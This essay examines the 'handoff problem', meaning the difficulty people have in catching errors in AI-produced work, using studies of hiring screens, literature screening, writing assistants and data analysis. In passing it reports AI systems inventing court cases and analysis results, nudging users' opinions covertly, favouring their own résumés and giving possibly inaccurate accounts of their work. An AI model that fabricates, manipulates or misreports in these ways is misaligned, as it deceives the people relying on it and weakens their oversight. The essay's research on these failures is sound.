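# The handoff problem in office work: finding and repairing errors in what AI has already produced

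## What the handoff problem is and where the idea comes from

The handoff problem is the difficulty a person has in taking over a task that an automated system has been doing without them. Psychologists and engineers first described it in industrial plants and cockpits, and self-driving cars later made it familiar to the public. It also arises in offices, when a worker receives a memo, spreadsheet or contract from an AI system and has to check it and correct any errors.

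In 2023 a New York lawyer cited six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. He had trusted the tool, and a reader cannot tell from the form of a citation whether the case exists. The court sanctioned him. Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving-car division, recounts the episode in his *Atlantic* essay *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (2026) and observes that the court blamed the lawyer, not the tool.

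The episode helps define some terms. The handoff is the point at which an AI system's work passes to a person, the reviewer, who must judge it and, if needed, take it over. The reviewer answers for the work whether or not they asked for it. Direct work means doing the task oneself from the source material, here by searching the case law, without starting from an AI result. Detection means noticing that something is wrong or missing, which the lawyer could have done by looking up the six cases. Repair means finding the cause of an error and correcting everything that depends on it, which can take much longer than detection. If the lawyer had struck out the six citations, he would still have had to work out which of his arguments relied on them and whether any real case could support those arguments instead.

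### Bainbridge's ironies

The idea goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge considered plants in which a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by in case something went wrong. Bainbridge thought the operator's job had become harder, even though there seemed to be less to do. There are several reasons for this, which are best considered separately because they don't all apply equally well to office work.

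One problem is that designers automate the steps they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody may have thought much about. Taking away the easy parts of a job can also make the remaining work harder.

Bainbridge's most useful claim for office work is about what she called working storage, the picture of a process's current state that operators keep in mind when they run it by hand. The picture consists less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions already made, which the operator will need for the next ones. It takes time to build, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over from the computer immediately must make decisions with minimal information and, she also worried, with rusty skills.

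Another problem is that a company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, but then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this task impossible, for reasons separate from the limits of human attention. In an office, her claim applies to only some outputs. A reviewer can look up a citation or add up a column without being more capable than the system that produced it, but has no similarly simple way to check a ranking of two hundred job applicants.

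Bainbridge also worried that automation can hide failures. An automatic controller compensates for a drifting variable, so the readings stay normal until the drift is too large to control. She concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She added that when a person has to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is somewhat less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the result cannot trace the steps back to where the disagreement begins.

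Bainbridge briefly cited a 1980 report by Ephrath that a system performed worse with computer aid than without it, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Checking may likewise take more effort than the help saves in any work where people review output instead of producing it directly. Bainbridge's paper argued from other people's studies and left open how large these effects are.

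### Out of the loop

Later researchers tested parts of the argument, and they usually called what the standby operator lacks "situation awareness". The American engineer Mica Endsley divided this concept into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A person is "out of the loop" when they supervise a process without following it, and so lack the knowledge needed to take over.

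Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. They studied how people with different levels of control over the decisions performed when the expert system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The researchers thought people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from active to passive processing, and they found that the size of the loss depended heavily on how much control people had kept. A follow-up, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), therefore explored arrangements between fully manual and fully automated work, in which the person stays involved by sharing the task with the machine.

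The 1995 result is about the time people need once a system has failed. It doesn't show how often they notice a wrong answer that arrives in the normal way. The relevant concept there is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. A slide presentation from the National Academies places it at the first of Endsley's levels, where people do what the automation recommends without looking at the underlying data. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues ran early trials of automation bias with decision aids for pilots. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), their work suggested that aids meant to reduce errors may be creating new types of error.

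Expertise only partly protects reviewers from automation bias. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists received suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experienced radiologists did better than beginners but still lost accuracy. In another radiology study the paper cites, however, readers gave correct AI predictions too little weight. Automation bias is only a tendency, and a reviewer who knows about it can overcorrect.

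### Google's test drivers

Around 2014 Google gave self-driving cars to some of its employees for their commutes and filmed them. The cars drove themselves most of the time and occasionally needed a human. The engineer David Rosenthal collects the press reports in his blog post *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026). The cameras recorded employees climbing into the back seat and out of an open window while the car was moving, and other test drivers dozed off. John Krafcik, the head of Google's car company Waymo, later told reporters, "It's hard to take over because they have lost contextual awareness."

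Google gave up on handing control back to the driver, and its next design had no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Waymo's present taxis can stop at known safe places along their routes and wait for help from remote staff, who advise the car on how to get past an obstacle but do not drive it. Rosenthal concludes from this history that as long as a handoff remains, better automation makes it worse, because the person who must take over has driven less and less.

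In a comment below his post, he distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a positive handoff, the computer detects a problem and transfers control to the person. In a negative handoff, the person decides that something is wrong and takes control from the computer. Krikorian's accident was a negative handoff. His Tesla was steering itself through a turn on a residential street when the wheel jerked one way and then the other. He grabbed it, and the car hit a wall, even though he had years of professional experience with this danger.

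Most office handoffs are negative, meaning that the system doesn't signal that a person needs to take over. A chatbot, for example, presents an invented court case in the same format and confident tone as a real one. Sometimes a system does stop to ask which year's figures it should use, or marks a paragraph as uncertain, but it can do this only for problems it has detected. For all other problems, the reviewer has to suspect that a handoff is needed and then start it.

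Rosenthal goes further and argues that making the computer better at informing the person will make matters worse, because the computer is wrong in both kinds of handoff and its information will be wrong too. This seems too strong for documents. A system can reach a false conclusion and still accurately list the files it opened, and the reviewer can check that list. A reader of his post raised a different problem, that the human may be the one who is wrong in a negative handoff. Reviewers can introduce errors into correct work as well as miss existing ones.

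### From the control room to the office

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley argues that Bainbridge's warnings still apply with AI, and that AI brings new difficulties because it takes on cognitive tasks and its limits are hard to see. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) compared the older research with user studies of generative tools, mainly programming assistants, in *Ironies of Generative AI*. They gave four reasons why these tools can slow people down: users move from producing work to evaluating it, the tools change the order in which people work, they interrupt people, and they make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. The last reason applies Bainbridge's point about leftover tasks to generative AI.

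In one experiment, Vaithilingam and colleagues compared GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as the programmer types, with ordinary autocomplete. People using Copilot more often failed to finish their tasks, and those who finished were no faster. These findings and the complaints about interruption are now dated, because tools of that generation offered a few lines or a block of code at a time, while current systems deliver entire programs and reports. People's work has since shifted further from producing to evaluating.

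By 2026 the comparison with supervised machinery had become common. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a two-part blog essay, applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents that do white-collar work while a person monitors them. Krikorian describes a user who reads a chatbot's answers carefully at first but by the third week is pasting them unread. In April 2026 the writer Dan Davies, in a passage Rosenthal quotes in his comments, supposed that language models replace most managers and that those who remain spend their time checking output. He asked how many words of ordinary business English one of them could check in a day before their mind wandered. Davies doubted that the figure would stay fixed, because managers want to look like exceptional supervisors and every company likes to believe that its own people can exceed it.

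Office reviewers usually have more time to step in than drivers do, but a heavy workload can reduce that advantage. According to Krikorian, drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally after a car returns control, and an emergency may not last that long. In a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the sensors of an Uber test vehicle detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds ahead, and the safety driver took the wheel with less than one second left. An office reviewer usually has minutes or days, and can open the sources, ask a colleague, or discard the draft and start again, which a driver halfway through a turn cannot do. Bainbridge granted that people can be "impressive problem solvers" when they work without time pressure, so the grimmest findings from cockpits and cars do not apply directly to office work. *AI and the ironies of automation* makes a similar reservation in its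 second part, but warns that people probably have to decide quickly and under stress more often than we think. Davies's question points to one reason, which is that a day is plenty of time to review one report but very little for forty.

The other difference makes the problem worse in office work. A driver who misses an error finds out at once, but a reviewer may not find out for months, when a client disputes an invoice or an auditor recomputes a total, and may never find out at all. In the meantime, the reviewer experiences every undiscovered error as a success. Davies contrasted judgement with legs, because you know immediately when your legs stop working.

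### What the reviewer has not learned

Slow reflexes are mostly not a problem in office work, so the remaining difficulty is a lack of knowledge. A person who does a task from the source material learns a good deal that never appears in the result. This knowledge is close to Bainbridge's working storage, except that it concerns a document rather than a boiler.

Part of the handoff problem is that the reviewer didn't choose the question. A lawyer who researches a brief herself has decided which issue is central to the dispute, and she remembers the other ways she might have framed it. If she only reviews a finished brief, she sees one framing with its answer already written. Simkute and colleagues cite a study of law exams in which students with AI assistance were more likely to miss hidden issues.

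The researcher has also read the cases she set aside, some of which may favour the other party. Simkute and colleagues found the same loss in other professions. Doctors who work from AI-generated records may lose track of a patient's history and then spend extra time recovering it. Programmers who took code from an assistant missed the competing answers and debate they were used to finding on question-and-answer sites.

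People who do the work themselves also have a sense of which parts are doubtful. The author of a report knows which figure came from a poor scan and which paragraph she wrote in a hurry. In the experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues, participants said they could not use their intuition about where a bug might be because they had not written the code, and some abandoned the code. A reviewer without that sense has to check every line equally closely or guess where to look.

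The last kind of knowledge is how the parts depend on one another. Whoever wrote the brief step by step knows that the claim for damages on page nine relies on a reading of the contract on page two, and that the reading relies on one case. If the case turns out to be bad, she knows which other parts of the brief are affected. A reviewer who discovers the bad case has to reread the brief from the beginning to find out.

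## When the AI has already framed the task: the case of screening

Framing a task means deciding what the question is, which options count and what a good answer would look like. Most later decisions depend on the framing, and a reviewer who did not choose the question has missed that first step. A manager who needs an accountant frames the task when she decides that the job is mainly about tax, that she will consider only people with five years' experience, and that experience with small firms is a plus. If an AI system writes the job description and the scoring sheet, it makes those choices for her, and she may read the ranked list without noticing that there were choices to make.

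Framing differs from automation bias and anchoring. Suppose the system gives an applicant 62 points out of 100 and leaves her off the shortlist. A manager who accepts this without opening her application shows automation bias. A second manager tries to score the application afresh and arrives at 66, although he would have given her 80 if he had not seen the first number. He shows anchoring, the pull of a first answer on later judgement. A third manager ignores the score, reads every line and rejects her because the scoring sheet asks for five years' experience and she has four. He shows the effect of framing, because he judged independently but used criteria that the system chose.

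So a reviewer can reject the AI's answer and still accept its question, criteria and list of options. Telling the third manager to trust the AI less would not help, because he already gives its score no weight. Recording his own score before seeing the AI's might prevent anchoring, but he would still be using the same scoring sheet, with the same criteria.

Screening means separating the few items in a large pile that deserve a closer look from the rest, which nobody will look at again. It is a good place to study the handoff problem because the criteria are usually written down and researchers can count the errors.

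### Who writes the criteria

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews with 22 recruiters in the United States about their use of generative AI, conducted between September and December 2025. Most felt that they alone made the hiring decisions. One director of recruitment said that his team did not use AI for any real decisions. He also said that Google's Gemini transcribes the team's conversation with the hiring manager and picks out its themes. The team then has AI generate the interview questions and the rubrics for assessing candidates, and he said they didn't have to do much to the results.

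Others described the same division of labour, taken further. One recruiter puts AI summaries of his interviews in the file for the hiring manager, and said that people very rarely go back to the transcript. Another uses an AI filter for the first screening and sees no need to check the applicants it rejects. A third "almost blindly" forwards the 15% of applicants that an AI agent approves. She still feels in control because she is responsible for the outcome and the agent does what she tells it.

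These recruiters seem to count only the final yes or no as a decision. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" of everything that comes before it. The interviews can't show how much this affects who gets hired, because 22 volunteers described their own habits and nobody compared the AI's rubrics with ones the recruiters would have written. The hiring manager also partly frames the task, because the AI works from a conversation with him. But unless he rereads the transcript, he is unlikely to notice that the summary left out a requirement he mentioned.

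### The applicants nobody reads

A reviewer is much more likely to notice that the AI wrongly included an applicant than that it wrongly excluded one, because the reviewer sees the shortlist but never opens the rejected applications.

Suppose that 200 people apply for a job and 20 of them are suitable. The system shortlists 30 people, of whom 14 are suitable, so it has wrongly included 16 people and wrongly excluded 6. A reviewer then reads all 30 shortlisted applications and judges every one correctly.

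| | System alone | After a perfect review of the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable applicants kept | 16 | 0 |
| Suitable applicants kept | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Suitable applicants lost | 6 | 6 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 178 (89%) | 194 (97%) |

The reviewer removes 16 errors but recovers none of the wrongly rejected candidates, who make up 3.5% of the 170 rejections. The review seems to her to have gone very well, because she has corrected every error she could see. The overall accuracy of 97% also looks excellent, even though the process has rejected 30% of the suitable candidates.

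Spot checks help less than one might expect. If she reads 20 of the rejections at random, she has a 47% chance of finding no suitable applicant, in which case she might reasonably conclude that the system's rejections are sound. To be sure of finding all six suitable applicants, she must be ready to read all 170 rejections, which would mean redoing the screening herself.

How much the six matter depends on the purpose of the screening. An employer with one vacancy and 14 good candidates may lose very little, and the harm falls on the six people who were screened out. The employer loses more if the six have something in common, for example if they all changed careers in their thirties and the scoring sheet penalised gaps in employment. A literature review aims to find every relevant study, so each wrong exclusion is a loss.

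### Recruiters with a recommendation in front of them

The best-known experiments on AI-assisted hiring leave this asymmetry out. Participants see every applicant together with a recommendation, so the experiments measure how far people follow the AI when no applicants are hidden.

The older study, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, predates recruiters' use of chatbots. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and gave each of them 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested people's skills, so he knew who was actually good at mathematics. He randomly assigned the recruiters to get no help or an algorithm that was right always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time, and he told those with an algorithm how accurate it was. After a practice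 phase, he scored their last 32 decisions.

Recruiters without help were right 72.3% of the time. Those with the 75% algorithm were right about 75.4% of the time, and those with the 85% algorithm about 74.4%. Dell'Acqua argued that good advice makes people stop paying attention. Recruiters with the weaker algorithm did spend about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one (the group without help spent 20 seconds in total), and they followed the advice less often.

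The finding about effort is solid, but the popular claim that better AI makes recruiters worse is poorly supported. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p is about 0.5). The two groups differ only on a second measure, which weights each decision by the recruiter's confidence, and the p-value there is 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the controls. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, also points out that the 85% algorithm would have done about ten points better without the recruiters, who introduced more errors than they corrected. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, partly because the two groups read differently worded praise of their algorithm as well as different accuracy figures.

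A newer experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), tested biased AI advice on 528 people in the United States. The researchers found them through an online platform, so most were not recruiters. For each job, participants saw five applications from men and had four minutes to choose three. Two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates had equally good work histories, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could set the direction and strength of its bias.

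Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally. When the AI recommended only the white candidates for a high-status job, participants chose a white majority 90% of the time. When it recommended only the non-white candidates, the figure fell to 9%. With a moderate bias, which the researchers had based on real language models, participants' choices matched the AI's rate almost exactly. In some conditions, even participants who called the recommendations poor moved towards them.

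Participants lost little by following the AI. The four qualified applicants were equally good and participants had to drop one, so they could use the recommendation as a tie-breaker without making a worse hire in any single case. The harm appears only across many cases, when one can see whom the ties favoured. Wilson and colleagues therefore show that a reviewer provides little protection against bias among similar candidates. They do not show that people would accept a clearly worse candidate on an AI's advice, because the AI never recommended the unqualified applicant.

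Real recruiters can sometimes look beyond the AI's list. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, a recommender system suggests candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters can use the suggestions, ignore them or go on to search the database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025 and compared how evenly each way of working treated women and men. Recruiters searching by hand produced fairer lists than the algorithm did, and the fairest lists came from recruiters who first looked at the recommendations and then searched for more people.

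This is the most encouraging result on reviewing AI shortlists, and I expect the second search explains it, because a recruiter who can search beyond the list can find people it omits.

However, Kaya and Bogers did not randomise which jobs used the recommendations. Recruiters decided job by job whether to look at them, often according to how hard the vacancy seemed, so the two groups of jobs may differ. We can also tell little from an even balance of women and men about how many suitable people of either sex the list left out. Jobindex trained the algorithm on replies from candidates whom recruiters had contacted, so a person whom nobody contacts cannot send a reply that would correct it.

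### Screening abstracts for literature reviews

In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study on a question. They write eligibility criteria, search databases, and read thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which papers to read in full. Here people frame the task and the AI only applies their criteria, so the asymmetry can be studied by itself.

Researchers in this field measure the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of eligible studies that the screening keeps, and precision is the share of kept studies that are eligible. In the hiring example, the system's sensitivity was 14 out of 20, or 70%, and its precision was 14 out of 30, or 47%. A perfect reviewer of the shortlist would raise precision to 100% but leave sensitivity at 70%.

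AI systems can do better than people at avoiding the screening error that people cannot repair later, which is excluding an eligible study. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six models on 23 medical reviews from the Cochrane Library. On a development set of 800 records, the best model found every eligible record, while the best human result was 77.5%. On 119,695 records from full searches, the best combinations of model and prompt found between 75.6% and 100%. Their precision was between 0.4% and 9.6%, so at worst a person would have to read about 250 records to find one eligible study. That is tedious, but when a cautious system keeps too many records, a reviewer can still find the ones it should have excluded.

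Screening systems that save more work can miss more eligible studies. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, which covered five reviews, Qwen 2.5 cut the screening workload by 76% to 99% but found only 77% to 89% of the eligible studies. Llama 3.1 found 90% to 100%, with somewhat smaller savings. Two models in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* found 67.5% and 80%, and the researchers concluded that neither should exclude studies alone. All these models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current performance, but they show how much the losses vary between models and reviews, which is a reason to measure them on the task at hand.

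An AI can drop records that people kept at the abstract stage without losing any study that the review finally includes. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* compared GPT-4o with people on a review that its team kept updating. The model kept every study that the team finally included, but in some rounds it kept only 58% of the records that people had passed at the abstract stage. People later rejected the other records after reading the full text, so dropping them early did no harm. However, the comparison treats the human decisions as correct, so it does not count a study as missing if the people missed it.

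These experiments compare AI with people, but they don't measure how many wrongly excluded studies a person would recover by checking the AI's rejections, which is what a reviewer needs to know. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem at the full-text stage by having two people screen the same papers as GPT-5, so people still assessed every paper the model rejected.

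### Writing assistants with opinions

A draft also includes some considerations and omits others. Experiments with opinionated writing assistants show that this selection can affect writers even when they are free to change every word.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to argue for one side. Independent judges found that the assistant's opinion had affected the posts, and a survey afterwards showed that it had also shifted the writers' own opinions.

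*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, extended this in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and standardised testing in schools. Attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards had reduced the shift, which surprised the team because such measures work against misinformation.

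In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by replaying writing sessions to 19 participants, asking what they had been thinking, and analysing the logs of 1,291 sessions. The assistant offered text whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, often before the writer had finished thinking of ideas. Writers then switched to judging whether they agreed with the suggestion. Topics the assistant had raised tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text the writers had accepted directly. A writer could reject the suggested sentence and still write about its subject. Like the recruiters, these writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

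In practice, people may edit very little. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) had 1,501 British adults write their views on political questions, then gave them an AI-written paragraph expressing the same opinion to edit until it reflected what they thought. They changed it 23% of the time, mostly in small ways. Some may have left the paragraph unchanged because it was good enough. The bias in the other experiments was deliberate, and their participants wrote about public controversies for strangers, so the size of the effect in an ordinary office memo is unknown.

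### Whether people frame the task better

One objection is that this compares AI with an ideal recruiter who does not exist. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 field study by Bertrand and Mullainathan in which applications with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Several recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed now rely on gut feeling and "vibe checks" because they no longer trust polished applications. One chief executive had been reluctant to hire an applicant whom a member of her team knew, but hired the applicant after ChatGPT shortlisted her and she did well on the take-home tests.

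AI can also add evidence that recruiters would otherwise lack. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) reports two experiments in which an AI system interviewed applicants before recruiters made a shortlist. Candidates shortlisted with this information passed a later human interview 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than candidates shortlisted from résumés alone. The interviewers did not know which group each candidate came from. The standard errors are large, at 8.5 and 11.8 points, so the true gain may be much smaller. Three quarters of the invited applicants never completed the AI interview, and recruiters could not see any suitable people among them, just as they could not see the six in the example.

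The objection is strongest on auditing. Anyone with access to a model can rerun it on the same résumés with the names changed, which is impossible with a recruiter's intuition. Wilson and colleagues did this to set the level of "moderate" bias in their study. They had three language models rank résumés that differed in racial signals, took the top tenth, and found that white candidates held between 61% and 84% of the places, depending on the comparison group and the status of the job. The audit could expose this serious bias only because the researchers had the full ranking, not just the shortlist.

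A model given written criteria may also use others. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that language models prefer résumés they wrote themselves, even when the content is equally good. In simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. No scoring sheet would list this preference, and a manager reading the shortlist would see only well-written résumés. Unlike a prejudiced recruiter, who harms applicants to one firm, a popular model can repeat the same preference at every firm that uses it.

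The objection is right that a recruiter's private criteria deserve no special trust and that fixed criteria are easier to test. But this advantage depends on someone examining the criteria before the screening and on the organisation keeping the rejected applications. Recruiters who accept a generated rubric with few changes and do not check the filter lose this advantage. For them, the evidence supports only the narrow claim that review can remove bad candidates from a list. It offers weak protection against bias between similar candidates, and it cannot recover rejected candidates whose applications nobody reads.

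## What is lost when context is compressed: the case of analysis

An AI system that analyses data may leave a reviewer only a paragraph. That paragraph depends on a table with perhaps thousands of rows and on a series of choices about which rows to use and what to calculate. This is compressed context, in which the source material and intermediate choices are reduced to a short result from which nobody can recover them. When an AI system screens job applicants, by contrast, a reviewer with enough time could still open the rejected applications.

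All summaries compress, which is why people want them. A manager who asks how complaints are going does not want to read 200 complaint files. But at the handoff, she has to judge the summary without the facts she needs, because it omits them. Someone who does the analysis herself also ends with a short paragraph, but she remembers the details she left out.

### The complaints that were still open

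Suppose a manager asks an AI system whether her team handled complaints faster in February than in January. She attaches a spreadsheet with one row per complaint, showing the date it arrived and the date the team closed it. In January, 100 complaints came in, and the team closed all of them in an average of 6.0 days. In February, another 100 came in. The team closed 80 of them in an average of 4.5 days, and the other 20 are still open after 30 days.

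The system first reads the request. It takes "faster" to mean fewer days between arrival and closing, although the manager might have cared more about how long customers waited for a first reply. It then selects each month's rows by date of arrival. The 20 open complaints have no closing date, so it can't calculate how long they took, and it drops them. Many spreadsheet and statistics programs do the same by default when they average a column with blanks. The system chooses the mean as its measure. Finally, it writes that the team resolved complaints faster in February, because the average time to resolution fell from 6.0 days to 4.5.

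Every number in this summary is correct, but the conclusion is wrong. If the 20 open complaints count as 30 days each, the February average is (80 × 4.5 + 20 × 30) ÷ 100 = 9.6 days. The true average will be higher, because none of those 20 has closed yet. The team became at least 3.6 days slower.

| Step | What the system chose | What the manager can see of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | "Faster" means fewer days from arrival to closing | The words "time to resolution" |
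| Selecting rows | Months go by date of arrival | Nothing |
| Handling missing values | Drop the 20 open complaints | Nothing |
| Choosing a measure | The mean | The word "average" |
| Summarising | Give two averages and leave out the counts | Two averages, with no hint that counts would matter |

The manager can check that 6.0 minus 4.5 is correct, but the paragraph leaves out the choice that decided the answer. If she had known that the February average covered 80 complaints out of 100, she could have asked about the other 20.

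A person working from the spreadsheet would probably have noticed 20 blanks in the closing column and had to decide how to handle them. Instead of 9.6, she could have reported that the team closed most complaints faster but left a fifth unresolved, which is probably the most useful answer. Or she could have used the median, the middle value when all the complaints are ordered by duration. She could have found it without guessing how long the open complaints would take, since they all belong at the slow end, and it may even have improved. The manager who reads only the AI's paragraph has no reason to think there was anything to decide.

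### The same data, opposite answers

Real analyses also depend heavily on choices like these. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents the same data and hypothesis and had each agent carry out a whole analysis alone. They ran almost 5,000 of these analyses, using four language models and three datasets. One dataset came from a well-known study in which 29 human teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

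The AI analysts disagreed as well. In one task, they tested whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely. The estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as which other variables an agent took into account and how it combined survey years. A separate AI auditor read the record of every run and rejected a third for faults such as invented results. The estimates from the runs that passed still differed in direction.

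The instructions also affected the results. Agents ordered to hunt for support found it far more often than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. That gap is close to a worst case, because the orders openly encouraged the agents to try analyses until one worked. Only describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. But a reader who receives one finished report sees neither the instructions nor the other reports that the same data could have produced.

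In the pilot study *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one stock-market fund. Most of their disagreement came from a few choices, and in some cases a single choice accounted for nearly all of it. Agents that made the same choice got similar results. A reviewer may therefore need only one or two facts about an analysis, as the manager needed only the number of open complaints.

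She still has to know which facts to ask for. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 items Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' analyses did not fit their fixed list of choices. A standard set of questions would probably miss many of the choices agents make.

### Checking the procedure and checking the data

A reviewer who has more than the final paragraph can check the procedure (what the system did) or the data (whether the numbers make sense). In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) observed 22 people with data-analysis experience at a large software company carrying out 52 checks, 39 of them on analyses that contained an error. The analyses came from OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which is long out of date, but reviewers' habits have probably changed less than the tool.

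In 41 of the 52 checks, people began with the procedure by reading the AI's explanation or code. They often turned to the data only after something seemed odd.

People catch different errors by reading the AI's explanation than by looking at the data. Two participants noticed from the explanation alone that the AI had filtered a table of flights in the wrong order. In another task, the AI had to list the five best-rated Nivea products and left out everything under the brand name "Nivea Men". A filter for the brand "Nivea" looks sensible in an explanation, but one participant found the error by looking through the product table and seeing a second brand.

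Checking the procedure can also give false confidence. The AI had to find how many items customers bought in November and later returned, and it counted units instead of different products. One participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, and accepted the result because it matched. The participant had compared the AI's answer with the AI's own reading of the question.

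The manager with the complaints could easily do the same. If she asks for the procedure, she learns that the system averaged the days to closing for complaints that arrived in February, which is what she wanted. An AI agent's account of its own work can be inaccurate, but this one would be true and still not help her. Checking the data doesn't help either if she opens only the table the system used for its average, because all 80 rows in it are complete. She has to go back to the original spreadsheet and count the complaints there.

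The participants in this study worked under good conditions. They knew they were looking for errors, they had a detailed description of what the analysis was for, and Gu and colleagues had prepared the intermediate tables for them.

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science read plain-language accounts of eight analyses by the model Llama 3.1 70B. Each task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus. The participants still missed flaws that could have led to bad decisions, and they flagged incorrect statements more often than missing elements. Most did not notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales had ignored holidays, although noticing this requires knowledge of marketing, not statistics.

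In a second survey, Virk and Liu set out the AI's method in separate steps. One task asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tried only $1,000. Eight out of nine people noticed this with separate steps, compared with five out of ten in the first survey. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four out of nine noticed, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracting. The groups were tiny and the second survey used newly generated answers, so the results are only suggestive.

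Experts who check work on their own data have a great advantage, but checking still takes them time. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) observed ten biologists who study how cells are arranged in tissue. The biologists used Claude Science, Anthropic's analysis tool for scientists, on their own images. One step in such work is to mark the boundary of every cell, and every later count depends on these boundaries. A scientist can check them only by laying them over the image.

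All ten scientists inspected images to judge the agent's work. The agent produced 75 visualisations during the sessions, but none were interactive, and four scientists opened a separate image viewer to inspect their data or results. One needed 24 minutes and several changes to the setup before the viewer worked. Eight of the ten had difficulty following what the agent was doing while it ran. The scientists knew the source material as well as anyone could, but they still had to work to view it again. Because they brought their own data, there was no answer key for counting the errors they missed.

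A small part of the source may be enough for checking an AI's answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers about documents, including some answers the researchers knew were wrong. They had either the full document, a few passages selected by a search tool, or an AI explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages did about as well as those with the full document, and worked faster. People with the AI explanation were also fast, but they trusted it too much and were less accurate. Unlike the passages, which restored part of the document, the explanation compressed it a second time. Passages are likely to help less with omissions, because a search for text that supports a claim does not look for facts the answer leaves out.

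### Summaries that lose their conditions

Summaries of text can omit the conditions attached to a finding, just as the complaints paragraph omitted the open cases. A medical abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. The model Llama 3.3 summarised this by calling the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. Its summary omits the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the length of the trial.

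In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether each summary turned a result about particular people into a statement about a whole category, moved a past-tense finding into the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. For 100 medical articles, they also had summaries that experts had written for a journal that digests research for doctors. The odds of a broadened claim of this kind were almost five times higher in the AI summaries than in the experts'.

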